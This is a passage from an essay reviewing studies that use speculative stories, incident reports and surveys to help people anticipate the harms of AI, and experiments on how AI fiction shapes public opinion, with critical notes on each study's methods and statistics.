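Some of the harms in the stories could also have come from the instructions. Before writing, all participants read a short introduction to generative AI that covered its problems with accuracy, attribution and bias. Inaccuracy and bias then appeared in all three groups' stories. Participants could easily have thought of these without help, but we can't tell from the study how many would have.

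The groups stressed different things. The researchers also asked whether a legal duty to disclose AI-generated content, then part of the draft EU AI Act, would change each writer's scenario. "Highly effective" was the most common answer in every group, but content creators were the most skeptical.

| Group | Stories | Harms this group stressed | Said disclosure would not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| News consumers | 35 | Damage to well-being, and not knowing what to trust | 15% |
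| Content creators | 41 | Many different ways in which journalism gets worse | 29% |
| Technology developers | 43 | Hacking and other security failures, though these were rare | 18% |

Each group had a different main character as well as a different role, so the results don't establish that people foresee the harms their own role teaches them about. Anyone who has to write about a newspaper reader will probably write about how that reader feels, whatever the writer does for a living. If some developers had written about readers and some readers about developers, the researchers could have separated the effect of the writer's knowledge from that of the character's point of view.

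Polish writers brought Russia's war against Ukraine into their stories and connected AI to wartime disinformation. This detail is more convincing because nothing in the instructions prompted it. The sample was less varied in other ways. Of the 119 writers, 106 were white, one was Black, and 84 had a university degree. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and suggest working with community organizations to reach other people. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) has since applied scenario writing to legal disputes, with lawyers and citizens in the EU and the United States.

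### From a harm to a demand

The 119 stories describe what people fear but not what they want done about it. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) asked people to pair an actor with an action, such as "schools" with "promote healthy behavior" in using generative AI.

The researchers picked ten harms from the earlier list, including unemployment, addiction and manipulation. Because people tend to combine several harms in one story, the researchers set the original stories aside and had GPT-4 write new ones about one harm each. Forty Americans each read three stories and proposed four pairs of an actor and an action for each. The researchers merged and cleaned the answers, which left 228 pairs involving 12 kinds of actor and 41 kinds of action. Another 86 people then rated how much they agreed with each pair and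 how urgent it was. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) takes the shortcut of AI-written stories further by having AI evaluate the scenarios as well.

The two surveys gave different impressions of what people want. In the first, participants gave government the most work, 27% of the pairs, just ahead of technology companies and news publishers. But among the five most urgent pairs for each harm, news publishers had 36% and government only 10%. Fact-checking did best, while bans and strict limits on AI did badly. Only one person proposed that technology companies get users' consent before training personalization algorithms, but raters gave the proposal 6.24 out of 7.

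A policymaker could learn from these results whom people hold responsible. Participants often named schools, and for unemployment they named unions, while laws like the AI Act mostly assign duties to the companies that make or use AI. Participants gave "Employers should not replace human jobs with AI" a fairly high rating of 5.08, but their opinions varied widely, so an official who proposed it should expect opposition.

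GPT-4o turned the results for each harm into a one-page fact sheet. Barnett and colleagues had one policy expert from their own team judge whether the sheets were useful, and have not tested them with policymakers. They also point out that some of the suggestions would be dangerous if a government simply adopted them. For example, punishing people who spread false information could become censorship.

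The ranking is less exact than it looks. Each rater judged 14 pairs for each of three harms, which gives

86 × 3 × 14 = 3,612 ratings

or about 16 for each of the 228 pairs. Agreement scores typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the standard error of a pair's average is about 1.5 ÷ √16, or roughly 0.4. The average across all pairs was 5.65. A pair that scored 5.9 may therefore be no more popular than one that scored 5.5, even among people like these raters, who were not a representative sample of anyone. The results make a good list of ideas and a poor league table.

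### What if nobody builds it?

Both of those studies start with harmful AI in a field the researchers chose. Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, let people choose the application themselves, and also asked what would happen if nobody developed it. Their survey has no characters or plot, but it takes its approach partly from design fiction and describes an invented technology. It has four steps:

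1. Participants read about "Tech-X", which resembles present-day generative AI, and "Tech-X 10", a far more capable version five to ten years away. They list tasks for each and choose the one that AI would change most.
2. They describe the benefits of using AI for this task, the harm if somebody misuses it and the harm if it fails. For each, they say who would feel it most and rate how large it would be.
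3. They imagine that nobody ever develops the application, and describe the harms and benefits of doing without it.
4. They decide whether it should exist, how sure they are and whether other people would agree.

The researchers recruited 295 people in the United States, with equal numbers from five ethnic categories and two age groups, so the sample was much more diverse than the European one.

When participants imagined misuse, 35% described social or psychological effects such as manipulation, misinformation and damage to mental health, and 33% described economic ones. When they imagined failure, economic harm was most common, at 34%, followed by physical harm at 30%. Some answers went beyond the experts' lists, such as the concern that if a medical AI makes mistakes, patients may stop trusting their doctors as well as the software. Experts paid more attention than participants to the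 environment and to the workers who label data for AI.

Fewer than 2% of the answers about misuse or failure mentioned environmental harm. Nobody had told these participants to write about news, so the instructions are less likely to explain why environmental harm was absent from the European stories. Lay people probably do overlook it, at least when nobody reminds them.

The questions about doing without AI brought out considerations that a list of harms such as errors and privacy leaks would miss. When asked what would be good about not developing their application, 43% mentioned human growth, such as learning skills or relying on each other. Two participants considered similar AI help with buying groceries. Both saw drawbacks to managing without it, but one opposed developing it because shopping makes people "go outside and interact in society".

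In the end, 83% of participants said that someone should develop their application. They had picked it from their own lists of tasks that AI could help with, so this figure doesn't measure support for AI in general. The best predictor of their answer was how bad they thought it would be to go without the application. The harm they expected from misuse had no statistically significant effect on whether they said yes, though it made them less confident in saying so. Mun and colleagues found this surprising. One possible reason is that people answered the questions about doing without AI immediately before deciding, so those answers were fresh in their minds. General attitudes mattered too, as 55% of those who rejected their application had also said that Tech-X should not exist, compared with 14% of all participants.

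Three researchers wrote the coding scheme from 80 of the responses, and GPT-4 applied it to the rest. Agreement between its codes and the human coders' was moderate to substantial, which is good enough for broad percentages but less so for finding rare harms. A harm mentioned only by the other 215 participants could easily have ended up under "other".

### Stories in three hands

For *Hopeful Failure*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) held two online workshops with a total of ten Black Americans. All were between 18 and 34 and had used AI tools, and eight had a bachelor's degree. The lead author, who is also Black American, was the only researcher to meet them and wanted the sessions to feel more like a campfire than a laboratory.

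The workshops adapted a Surrealist drawing game in which one player draws a head, the next a body and the last the legs, without seeing the whole figure. In the workshops, three people each wrote one part of a story, either the beginning, the crisis or the ending, in eight minutes. Whoever wrote the ending could not see the beginning. The lead author set the scene with a tale in which glowing crystals found in the Amazon reveal the future, and asked participants to imagine a world where AI and society live in harmony.

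In "Translator", one of the ten stories, the first writer imagined augmented reality glasses that remove language barriers by adding pictures to a conversation. The second writer put them on a woman who meets a stranger in a park. The glasses report the stranger's speech as "inconclusive", and the stranger storms off. The woman runs after the stranger and tries again, but the glasses can't pick up the tone and accent, and they fill her vision with broken images until she takes them off. The third writer had her remember a "great Eye" that understands every language and accent. It tells her about the stranger and updates her glasses.

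The harm falls mainly on the stranger, who may not own a pair. In the discussion afterwards, one participant said that people aren't always receptive to what she says because they don't understand her dialect. Another said that if AI leaves out a language, its speakers may feel they have to switch to English, and eventually fewer people will speak it. A label like "accent bias" would cover the failed conversation but not the gradual loss of a language.

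This problem was already known before the story, though. At the start of the workshop, the lead author had reminded participants of an earlier session on cultural exclusion and the erasure of African American Vernacular English. The failure was also well documented. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues had tested speech recognition from five large technology companies and found that it got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The workshop added an account of what such errors might do to people over time.

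Basoah and colleagues emphasize a different pattern, which they call "hopeful failure". Technology kept breaking down in the stories, although the prompt had asked for harmony, and the characters coped by relying on themselves and their neighbors. But the researchers had also asked participants to put a problem beneath the harmonious surface in the middle of the story, suggested that AI had played a significant role in it, and asked them to end with how the main character solved it. Almost anyone who followed these instructions would have written about AI trouble and a resourceful hero, so the pattern is weak evidence about Black Americans or about AI.

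The details are more informative, because the instructions didn't supply them. In one story, a 16-year-old named Sandy loses the AI watch that runs her day and can't leave her bedroom, because the watch also controls the lock. In another, a public help screen asks a vampire whether it is lost, accepts the answer and guides it to its next victim. The premise is absurd, but a helpful assistant could lead a stalker to somebody's home in the same way. One story, about AI that the government puts into people's minds, broke the rule that the ending should solve the conflict. In its ending, the government crushes the protests and makes the leaders disappear.

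### Black futuring

Some researchers prefer not to start with harm. In Black futuring, a form of speculative design, Black people imagine futures from their own experience and wishes instead of appearing in futures imagined by others. In 2021 Christina Harrington and Tawanna Dillahunt published a case study of remote speculative design with Black young adults. *Virtual Takeovers in the Metaverse* (2024) cites their study alongside a paper that calls for speculative design to expand "towards Black futuring".

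*What If AI Carried Her Imagination?* (2026) describes a weekend program in which Black girls create stories with AI. The program draws on Afrofuturism, a tradition that imagines liberating futures through technology and science fiction from a Black perspective. It also uses counter-storytelling, in which the girls make their own versions of traditional characters.

Such a program can still bring out harms, but indirectly. If a girl invents a heroine who looks and talks like her, and the AI tool keeps changing the heroine back into the usual princess, the girl has found a fault without being asked to imagine a dystopia. Basoah and colleagues give another reason to begin with hope. Stories about harm can be used to hold powerful companies to account, but they can also make people relive violence and pain they have already suffered. Basoah and colleagues add that compulsory optimism would be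 no better, since it leaves no room for criticism.

### Other people's present

A sharp criticism of speculative design is that the terrible futures it imagines have already happened to other people. In *Futuristic Gizmos, Conservative Ideals*, Prado de O. Martins and Vieira de Oliveira call the field "a bit too spoiled and self-centered". The essay expands two texts they put online in 2014. One, Parede's *Cheat Sheet for a Non- (or Less-) Colonialist Speculative Design*, accuses designers of ignoring or glossing over "issues of race, class and gender privilege".

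According to this argument, designers at well-funded institutions imagine what would frighten people like themselves. In their fictions, a comfortable person comes under constant surveillance or loses a livelihood to a machine. Poorer people, and people the police already watch closely, may recognize these harms from their everyday lives. Designers who present the harms as the future overlook these people's testimony and suggest that society still has plenty of time to prevent them.

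An article in ACM Ubiquity opens with a parent who is late for the school run and whose car refuses to start, because an algorithm has learned that parents in a hurry tend to speed. It then turns to COMPAS, software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. American judges had already used its scores, and it wrongly marked Black people as likely reoffenders more often than white people. So in the story, a car owner who might be late for work suffers an injustice that Black defendants had faced in court.

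The article does make the comparison itself. A reader with no experience of courts may understand a false prediction better after imagining that car. This is a reasonable use of fiction, but it teaches people about a known harm rather than finding a new one. The parent's version also leaves out how much the defendants had to lose.

Experts' own interests can narrow a workshop in the same way. For *Understanding and Mitigating New Harms in Immersive and Embodied Virtual Spaces*, Freeman, Frommel and colleagues (2024) had 26 experts write six dystopian episodes using the Black Mirror Writers Room exercise. In one, a man stalks a woman he believes is his wife, because scammers had married him to an AI copy of her built from stolen photographs. The researchers say that the workshop's four themes were the ones that most interested participants, not necessarily the most pressing. Accessibility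 came up but did not become a theme, though disabled users might well have put it first.

Inviting other people does not automatically solve the problem. Basoah and colleagues summarize an argument by Harrington and others that conventional design workshops can alienate Black participants with unfamiliar jargon, craft supplies and activities that treat adults like children. Researchers may also imagine scenarios on a community's behalf. In 19 of the 59 papers in Barnett and colleagues' review of scenario research, the researchers created the scenarios from their observations of a community. Observation is better than guesswork, but the researcher still decides which parts of people's lives to include.

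A Parede reports that some designers think the criticism greatly exaggerates the problem. They could now point out that the method does not require a wealthy author, since several hundred members of the public have taken part in the studies described here. Whether this adequately answers the criticism depends on how much control those people had.

| Study | Who chose the subject | Who imagined the harms | Who sorted the answers | What has come of it |
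|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kieslich and colleagues | Researchers | 119 Europeans | Researchers | A later survey reused the list of harms |
| Barnett and colleagues | Researchers, from the earlier list | GPT-4 wrote the stories, and 40 Americans proposed remedies | Researchers | Fact sheets, not tested with policymakers |
| Mun and colleagues | Participants chose the application | 295 Americans | Researchers and GPT-4 | Published responses that others can study |
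| Basoah and colleagues | Researchers, led by a Black American | Ten Black Americans | Researchers, with comments from participants | Published stories |

The researchers' control over the subject matters because it affects which harms participants describe. The European study asked for harms "in five years from now". An illustrator who had lost work to an image generator the month before would have had to describe that loss as a future harm to follow the instructions, which is what the critics complain about. *Particip-AI* gave people more freedom, but it still began with a powerful new technology and asked what that technology could do. *Dream the Dream* (2026), a series of design fiction workshops on how LGBTQ+ and cisgender people might communicate in virtual worlds, started by asking what the technology agenda leaves out. A team working on AI could ask the same question before mentioning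 any product.

The sorting also removed some remedies that people could have tried themselves. In the study of actors and actions, the researchers set aside proposals that no policy could carry out, such as families taking time off from the news and talking about it together. This was sensible for a fact sheet aimed at officials. The four researchers all identify as white, and they acknowledge that this biases their work. Basoah and colleagues went further by inviting participants to comment on the interpretation of their stories. Any survey could easily do something similar by sending writers the labels that researchers gave their stories and asking what they leave out.

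The main weakness of these studies is that no company or agency had promised to respond to what participants said. Participants could speak from experience, whereas Google's engineers could change a product but had to imagine the people it might hurt. If the maker of translation glasses had agreed beforehand to test every accent that participants named and to publish the error rates, "Translator" could have led to a measurement within weeks.

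These studies do more to address the complaint about who gets to imagine the future than the complaint about who gets to decide it. A stronger response would also let participants choose not to discuss the future. For example, if Morning Call's designers invited older clients to imagine home care in 2031, the clients might prefer to talk about the visits the county cut last winter.

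## Experiments on whether stories help people find more harms

An engineer who names a harm after reading a story might have thought of it anyway. Most of the workshops and surveys described so far had no comparison group, so they can't show whether the stories helped. A few experiments do have one, but they test short texts rather than films or props, and they mostly count harms without checking whether the harms are real.

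### Three groups and a model card

The most direct test is *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, which Xingmeng Zhao and colleagues at the University of Texas at San Antonio released in October 2025 and published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. They recruited 45 people and randomly assigned 15 to each of three groups. Everyone began with a 15-minute tutorial on model cards, short documents that explain what an AI system is for and where it might fail.

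The control group then went straight to the task. The second group first read two short stories about an AI product, one where it helps somebody and one where it does harm. The third group encountered the stories in a chat room, where AI agents playing experts, such as a nurse and an engineer, discussed the product for about 15 minutes. Participants could join in, and the software offered them hints and "what if" questions.

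The three products were an app that reads stress and emotion from video of a face, a system that constantly listens to older people with dementia, and a tool that estimates carbohydrates from photographs of meals. A language model wrote the stories. In one example from the paper, a therapist trusts an app that takes a student's slight smile as a sign of stability. The therapist skips the questions about suicide and offers advice on time management, and nobody notices the student's crisis. Morning Call misreads Joan's good manners in much the same way.

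Participants then wrote at least two good and two bad uses of an AI system on a model card, listing the people involved and the outcome. Two coders sorted the harms into 17 types from a published taxonomy. Zhao and colleagues measured the variety of each group's answers with Shannon entropy.

| Group | Harms counted | Types that appeared | Entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 62 | 7 | 2.329 |
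| Story only | 69 | 10 | 2.927 |
| Story with discussion | 68 | 17 | 3.701 |

The stories made the harms people listed much more varied but barely changed the number, which isn't surprising since everyone had the same minimum to write. Seven types of harm appeared only in the discussion group, including economic loss, cultural harms and violence that technology makes easier. The answers about benefits followed the same pattern, with entropy, a measure of variety, rising from 2.407 to 3.242 to 3.868.

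In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues write that people who read no stories focused mainly on "privacy and well-being (79.1%)", but that figure also includes a third category from the results, loss of a service or benefit (24.2%). Diminished health or well-being (32.3%) and privacy violations (22.6%) together come to about 55%. Loss of a service or benefit is an important category for healthcare because it would include Joan's lost visits.

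### What entropy rewards

The formula for entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers in one type, and the sum runs over every type that appears. If all answers are of one type, H is zero. If they are spread evenly, H is the base-2 logarithm of the number of types, so the maximum for 17 types is about 4.09 bits.

Suppose one team gives 20 answers about Morning Call, of which 8 concern privacy, 6 distress and 6 lost care. The shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so

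H = 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 ≈ 1.57

A second team spreads its 20 answers evenly over ten types. Each share is 0.1, and H is log₂ 10, or about 3.32.

The results are easier to picture as 2^H, the number of equally common types that would produce the same entropy. This number is about 5, 7.6 and 13 for the three groups in the experiment.

A team's entropy is higher when its answers cover many types and are spread evenly among them. It doesn't measure whether a harm could happen, how bad it would be or how precisely somebody described it. The second Morning Call team would still get 3.32 if nine of its ten types were absurd. A good idea can even lower the score. In the earlier example, the aide points out that clients will learn to groan on the phone. This is a new cause that needs a different remedy, but a coder would probably file it under loss of a service, along with Joan's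 lost visits, and another answer in a popular category would tend to lower the team's entropy.

Zhao and colleagues defend breadth as a suitable measure early in design, when a team that considers only a few familiar risks may miss others. They treat it as a sign of how widely people reflected, and don't claim that every harm is plausible or worth acting on. This is reasonable, but it means the experiment can't show that stories helped anyone find a real harm.

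Their entropy figures also describe groups rather than individuals. A group's entropy would rise if each member thought more broadly or if each member focused on a different harm. A company with three designers would want to know which happened.

### Repetition, discussion and chance

Participants may have repeated what they had just read. When the researchers asked what the stories had revealed, one participant mentioned "masking of feelings", which is the central harm in the story about the therapist. The language model that generated the stories was also instructed to look for stereotyped predictions and neglected cultural context. People who only read stories mentioned stereotyping 7 times, compared with 2 in the control group, and mentioned social groups that a system erases 4 times, compared with 0. The published counts do not separate harms that the stories contained from harms that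 people thought of themselves.

The largest result is especially hard to interpret because, in addition to the stories, people in the third group had hints, more time and a discussion with simulated experts. Their sessions lasted 45 to 55 minutes, compared with 30 to 45 for the control group. No group had the discussion without a story, so the rise from 2.927 to 3.701 could come entirely from the experts. The comparison between the control group and the people who only read the stories is easier to interpret, though the readers also saw five extra slides about using stories to think about harm.

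The sorting was not very reliable either. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two coders on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.44 for harms and 0.40 for benefits. Four of the 17 types in the discussion group rest on a single answer each, so relabeling those four answers could lower the count to 13. The entropy result is less sensitive to such changes than the count. If the coders had put all four answers into the group's most common category, the group's entropy would have fallen only to about 3.40.

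The phrase "all 17 harm types" also sounds more complete than it is, because an appendix lists 21 types and the results include only the 17 that came up at least once. Environmental harm is one of the four missing types. News readers and survey participants overlooked it too, and stories that omit it will not remind readers of it.

Zhao and colleagues report test statistics in the hundreds for the differences in entropy, which no study of 45 people could justify. They used bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws new samples from the same data. A test that treats these samples as new data gives a larger statistic as more are drawn, even though the number of participants stays the same. A standard approximation based on the published counts puts the discussion group about 8 standard errors above the control group, and the readers about 3.5 above it. Even these figures are too high,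 because the approximation treats several answers from one person as independent. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the discussion group's result, but the smaller effect of reading is less certain.

The researchers repeated the study with 150 participants simulated by a language model and found the same ordering. They call this converging evidence, but it may instead support the explanation that participants repeat topics from the material they are given. The simulated discussion group received a transcript in which experts debated risks such as cultural bias. That group mentioned cultural harm 34 times, and the other two groups never mentioned it. We can learn little about human imagination from a language model repeating a topic in its instructions.

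Most of the human participants had backgrounds in computing or data, and all had shown an interest in model cards or AI ethics. Two nurses and one person in medicine also took part. The researchers argue that similar backgrounds make the effect of the stories easier to isolate. That is true when comparing the groups, but a home-care aide might gain less from a story than a programmer, because the aide already knows what clients conceal.

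### Filling in the end of a sentence

Much shorter stories can also draw out harms. In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) built a system that lists the people an AI product might affect and the ways it might go wrong, then writes a vignette for each combination. Each vignette puts the reader in somebody's place and stops mid-sentence. One for Morning Call might read, "You are a client's daughter. The system decides that your mother is well when she is not. You may be harmed because..."

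The researchers tried this on five uses of AI: hiring, loans, content moderation, monitoring of workplace messages and disease diagnosis. Crowd workers and the language model GPT-3 completed the vignettes, producing 4,113 answers. The researchers kept the work of 98 crowd workers, after rejecting and replacing about 40% of responses for gibberish, impossibly fast completion or failed attention checks. Only 7% of the final answers were nonsense or not harms, though an answer could pass this check and still be very unlikely.

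Changing the error in the vignette changed the harms that people and the model described. They described more stereotyping and demeaning treatment when software for policing messages missed toxic language, and more lost jobs and opportunities when it wrongly accused somebody. Making an error repeated or especially serious had no detectable effect, perhaps because the vignette's wording barely changed. A design team can apply this result with little effort by writing two stories, one in which Morning Call wrongly finds a client well and another in which it wrongly finds a client ill.

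Vignettes that named a kind of harm, such as financial strain, led to more answers about that kind of harm. This is useful to a team that wants to explore financial harms, but it also strengthens the suspicion that Zhao and colleagues' participants named harms because their stories suggested them.

Buçinca and colleagues emphasize that crowd workers and GPT-3 together produced more diverse harms than either did alone. For workplace monitoring, the crowd covered an average of 13.7 types of harm per affected group, GPT-3 covered 14.1, and the two combined covered 19.2. But the combined set had six completions of each vignette, three from people and three from the model, while each separate set had only three. Combining two lists can't reduce the number of types covered, so some increase was almost guaranteed. A fair test would have compared the combined set with six completions from people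 alone and six from the model alone.

There is better evidence that the two sources complement each other. The crowd's answers had relatively more legal, reputational and stereotyping harms, while GPT-3's output had more failures of service and lost opportunities. The mix differed significantly in four of the five uses. But GPT-3 is very old by 2026 standards, and a current model might cover much of what the crowd added.

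The researchers also interviewed nine specialists in responsible AI, who brainstormed harms and then looked through the system's list. All nine found sensible harms on the list that they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the stress on content moderators despite knowing how hard their job is. This evidence is only the specialists' opinion, but they have relevant experience.

The specialists also warned that the system replaces thinking of harms with reviewing them. The 4,113 answers come to about 820 for each use of AI. At 20 seconds per answer, reading alone would take more than four and a half hours for each use. One specialist could imagine telling executives about 700 legal issues to win a bigger budget, though 700 completions of similar sentences aren't 700 separate problems. Others worried that teams would copy the list and never learn to think of harms themselves. Buçinca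 and colleagues therefore recommend the system mainly as a second check, after the team has made its own list.

### Starting from things that happened

An incident report can make a harm as concrete as a story can, and nobody can call the event impossible because it happened. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested Farsight, a tool that uses such reports. As someone writes instructions for an AI application, Farsight shows news articles about related incidents and uses a language model to suggest uses, affected people and harms, which the user can edit and add to.

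In the experiment, 42 people at Google first spent up to ten minutes listing harms that an AI email summarizer could cause, without help. They then examined a toxicity detector with one of three aids: Farsight, a reduced version called Farsight Lite, or a document combining Microsoft's harm-modeling questions with a taxonomy of 20 harms. Finally, they listed harms that an article summarizer could cause, this time without the aid, to test whether they had learned anything from it.

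| Aid | People | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | 14 | +3.00 |
| Questions and taxonomy | 14 | −0.14 |

This experiment is the best evidence that concrete examples teach people more than a plain guide does. Both increases were statistically significant. The tests compared each group with its own first attempt rather than comparing the groups with each other, but the difference between the groups is large. The experiment also sensibly guarded against copying by having people practice on a toxicity detector and then think about a summarizer.

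The Farsight study doesn't show that fiction works, because Farsight didn't use stories. It also can't show whether people learned from the incidents or the generated harms, because they saw both. In an earlier study, ten people who build AI prototypes rated the helpfulness of generated use cases at 4.1 out of 5 and related incidents at 3.3, but people don't always learn most from what they rate highest.

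The checklist may be more useful than the −0.14 result suggests, because the people tested had used it for one session and no longer had it in front of them. The test therefore did not measure how well people do while using the checklist.

Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Wang and colleagues also asked how likely and severe the harms were. Seven raters, including four of the researchers, judged the harms without knowing which aid a person had used. Average likelihood and severity did not change, but the raters hardly agreed with one another, with kappas of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. The extra harms might have been as serious as the first ones, or the ratings might have been too noisy to reveal a difference. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that raters did not have to be experts in the application or people it would affect.

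*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) relies more heavily on past events. Its system searches 2,034 recorded incidents for those most relevant to a new product, comparing features such as the technology, the setting and the users. It then generates a scenario in which the new product fails in a similar way.

A search like this could help with Morning Call. One record in RiskLens describes how insurers used AI from a company called naviHealth to deny coverage for care after a hospital stay, reportedly sometimes when patients still needed it. A team that read this record would have a real precedent for software that reduces care. The team would still have to work out that a polite client might have her care reduced because she said she was fine.

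Twenty-one people familiar with AI, mainly graduate students and researchers, drew a diagram of their plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens and then revised the plan. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. They also agreed, with an average rating of 4.24 out of 5, that they had considered a broader range of risks. But there was no control group, as Tang and colleagues point out, and anyone who spends an hour or more revising a plan is likely to prefer the second version.

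Participants' comments suggest that incidents and scenarios help in different ways. One person began with a "gut feeling" and found that the sources made the judgment easier to defend. The generated scenarios scored 4.43 for inspiration, but the same person complained that one about people sharing too much with an AI seemed disconnected from the privacy incident it was based on. Mixing the two is risky because a true report can make an invented sequel seem more credible.

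In the paper's most impressive result, GPT-4o chose the incidents that RiskLens recommended over those from a simpler text search in 86.2% of comparisons. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train RiskLens, so some agreement was likely. The researchers checked 50 comparisons against a human judgment and found 86% agreement, which is reassuring about relevance. But these results don't show that people who read the recommended incidents found more harms.

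### Stories with and without a law

Fiction can also help people compare remedies. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) started with the 50 harms to news and media that Kieslich and colleagues had drawn from 119 people's stories. GPT-4 wrote scenarios about these harms, set in the United States in 2029, then rewrote each scenario as if Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires labels on some AI-generated content, were in force.

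The researchers dropped 11 harms that GPT-4 could not depict reliably and kept 117 pairs of stories. Six of the 234 raters rated each pair. On a five-point scale, the law lowered average severity by 0.38 from 3.66. It also lowered the estimated number of people affected by 0.23. Severity did not change significantly for harms to education, security or social cohesion.

These results show how serious the stories seemed, not what the law would do. GPT-4 generated the events that followed the law, and its versions could be optimistic. In one story, a fabricated scandal forces a politician out of a race. In the version with the law, the article about the scandal carries a label, and all its readers pay attention to the fact-checkers. Almost anyone would rate that ending as less severe, but real readers might ignore the label. A control rewrite that mentioned an irrelevant law would have helped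 show how much of the improvement came from asking for a second version.

The method could still help an official find questions to investigate. If labels make little difference even in a favorable story about hacking, the official should probably look for another remedy. A team could use the same exercise with Morning Call to compare a right to appeal with a compulsory visit from a nurse, but would need evidence from real clients before choosing one.

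In the same study, GPT-4 kept returning to a few harms when the researchers gave it only a broad theme. Nine of its ten stories about well-being involved mental harm and none involved physical harm. It included a wider range of harms only when the researchers gave it the detailed list drawn from people's stories. Teams that rely on a model to imagine harms may therefore miss some. Newer models may do better, but a team can easily check by asking for ten stories and counting the different harms in them.

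### Fiction, incidents or a checklist

The evidence suggests that concrete examples help more than a guide alone, but not that invented examples help more than real ones. Wang and colleagues tested learning better, but their successful tool included both real incidents and generated harms. Zhao and colleagues tested stories directly, but compared them only with no material at all, so a newspaper article might have broadened people's answers just as much.

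Each kind of prompt has a weakness that another could cover. An incident shows that a harm can happen, but only after someone has suffered it and someone else has reported it. A story can show an unprecedented chain of events, but its author may get the chain wrong, and a vivid story can make the harm seem more probable than it is. A checklist is dull and explains little, but an entry for "environment" would remind people of a harm that they and their stories tend to leave out.

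A team with an afternoon to spend could sensibly list harms unaided, read about a few incidents, use a story to explore what the incidents don't cover, and finish with the checklist. The unaided list gives the team something to compare later answers with. No experiment has tested this order.

None of these studies compares a story, an incident report and a checklist for the same product. A study of Morning Call could have one group read the complaint form, another the naviHealth record and a third a taxonomy, all for the same length of time. Researchers would count only the harms each group named that were not in its own material. Home-care aides and nurses would then judge whether each harm could happen and how much it would matter, without knowing which material each group had read.

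Such a study would need more people than any group described here. The effect sizes in the Farsight study suggest that the change in a person's list varied with a standard deviation of about two harms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one harm between two groups, the usual calculation gives

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² ÷ 1² ≈ 63 people per group

The groups in the Farsight and healthcare experiments had 14 or 15 participants each. A study with three groups of 63 would still be fairly cheap, since it would need 189 participants and Barnett and colleagues recruited 234 raters online.

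Other comparisons are missing too. A fourth group could discuss Morning Call without reading anything, which would separate the effect of reading a story from the effect of discussion. Another study could give the same story to programmers and to aides. These experiments also tested only text on a screen, so they can't show whether a film or a physical prop would justify its cost. Finally, researchers should compare people's answers with a list of harms from a current AI model, because a story is worth a team's time only if its readers find something that the list lacks.

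## Experiments on how AI fiction affects opinions and AI models

A story that helps a design team find harms might also frighten the public more than the evidence warrants. Critics have often accused the campaign to ban autonomous weapons of this kind of alarmism because it calls the weapons "killer robots". Gregory McNeal accused campaigners of "scare tactics" in *Forbes*. Ed Finn argued in the *New York Times* that people worry too much about rogue machines, and that stories about them influence decisions about how AI should work.

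The charge combines three effects that can occur separately. Fiction can change what people notice, how likely they think a harm is, and which policies they support. Suppose a neighbor of Joan Pryce reads the complaint form about Morning Call, the invented phone service. She might notice automated calls more, think her county is more likely to pay for home visits by score, or decide that clients should have a right to appeal. She could support the right to appeal while thinking the harm unlikely, because an appeal costs little. A change in her policy views would therefore not show that the form had distorted her estimate of how likely the harm is.

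### Support for a ban, a rebellion or a robot

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, first tested whether the name "killer robots" frightens people. In her survey of 1,000 US citizens, reported on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, half read about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" and half about the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". The label made almost no difference. With 500 people in each group, a gap of less than about six percentage points could be due to chance, so a large effect is unlikely, but the survey could have missed a small one.

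Carpenter and Kevin Young then tested the effect of films as well as the label, in an experiment published in 2018. They describe it in an essay for Good Authority, a political science site. They showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they had science fiction in mind, and half answered it afterward. The researchers also varied whether the survey called the weapons "killer robots". Neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect overall.

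People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and even more opposed if they were asked about the films first. The first result is only a correlation, and people who choose to watch a lot of science fiction may differ from others in many ways. The second is better evidence that the films influenced opinion, because the order of the questions was random. But question order had an effect only among those who had seen the most science fiction, and researchers who look at subgroups after finding no overall effect are more likely to find something by chance.

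When people explained their opposition in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons, and only a few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans mainly fear the weapons themselves. That is a reasonable reading, although people don't always know where their fears come from.

Fiction may have more influence on what people consider a justified response. In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) found that dystopian stories consistently made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it, contrary to what many critics of the genre assume.

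These experiments concerned dystopian fiction in general, not AI. They still raise the possibility that a film about an AI company beyond the law's reach could make viewers more sympathetic to sabotage without making them more worried about AI, an effect that a survey measuring only fear would miss.

Fiction can also make a technology more familiar. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films. In *Robot & Frank*, an aging jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. The other, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, has no robots and is about a man who says he is building a time machine. The students answered questions on five-point scales immediately afterward and again about two weeks later.

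| Outcome | Difference after the robot film | Difference two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Having a clear idea of what a care robot is | +1.00 | +0.97 |
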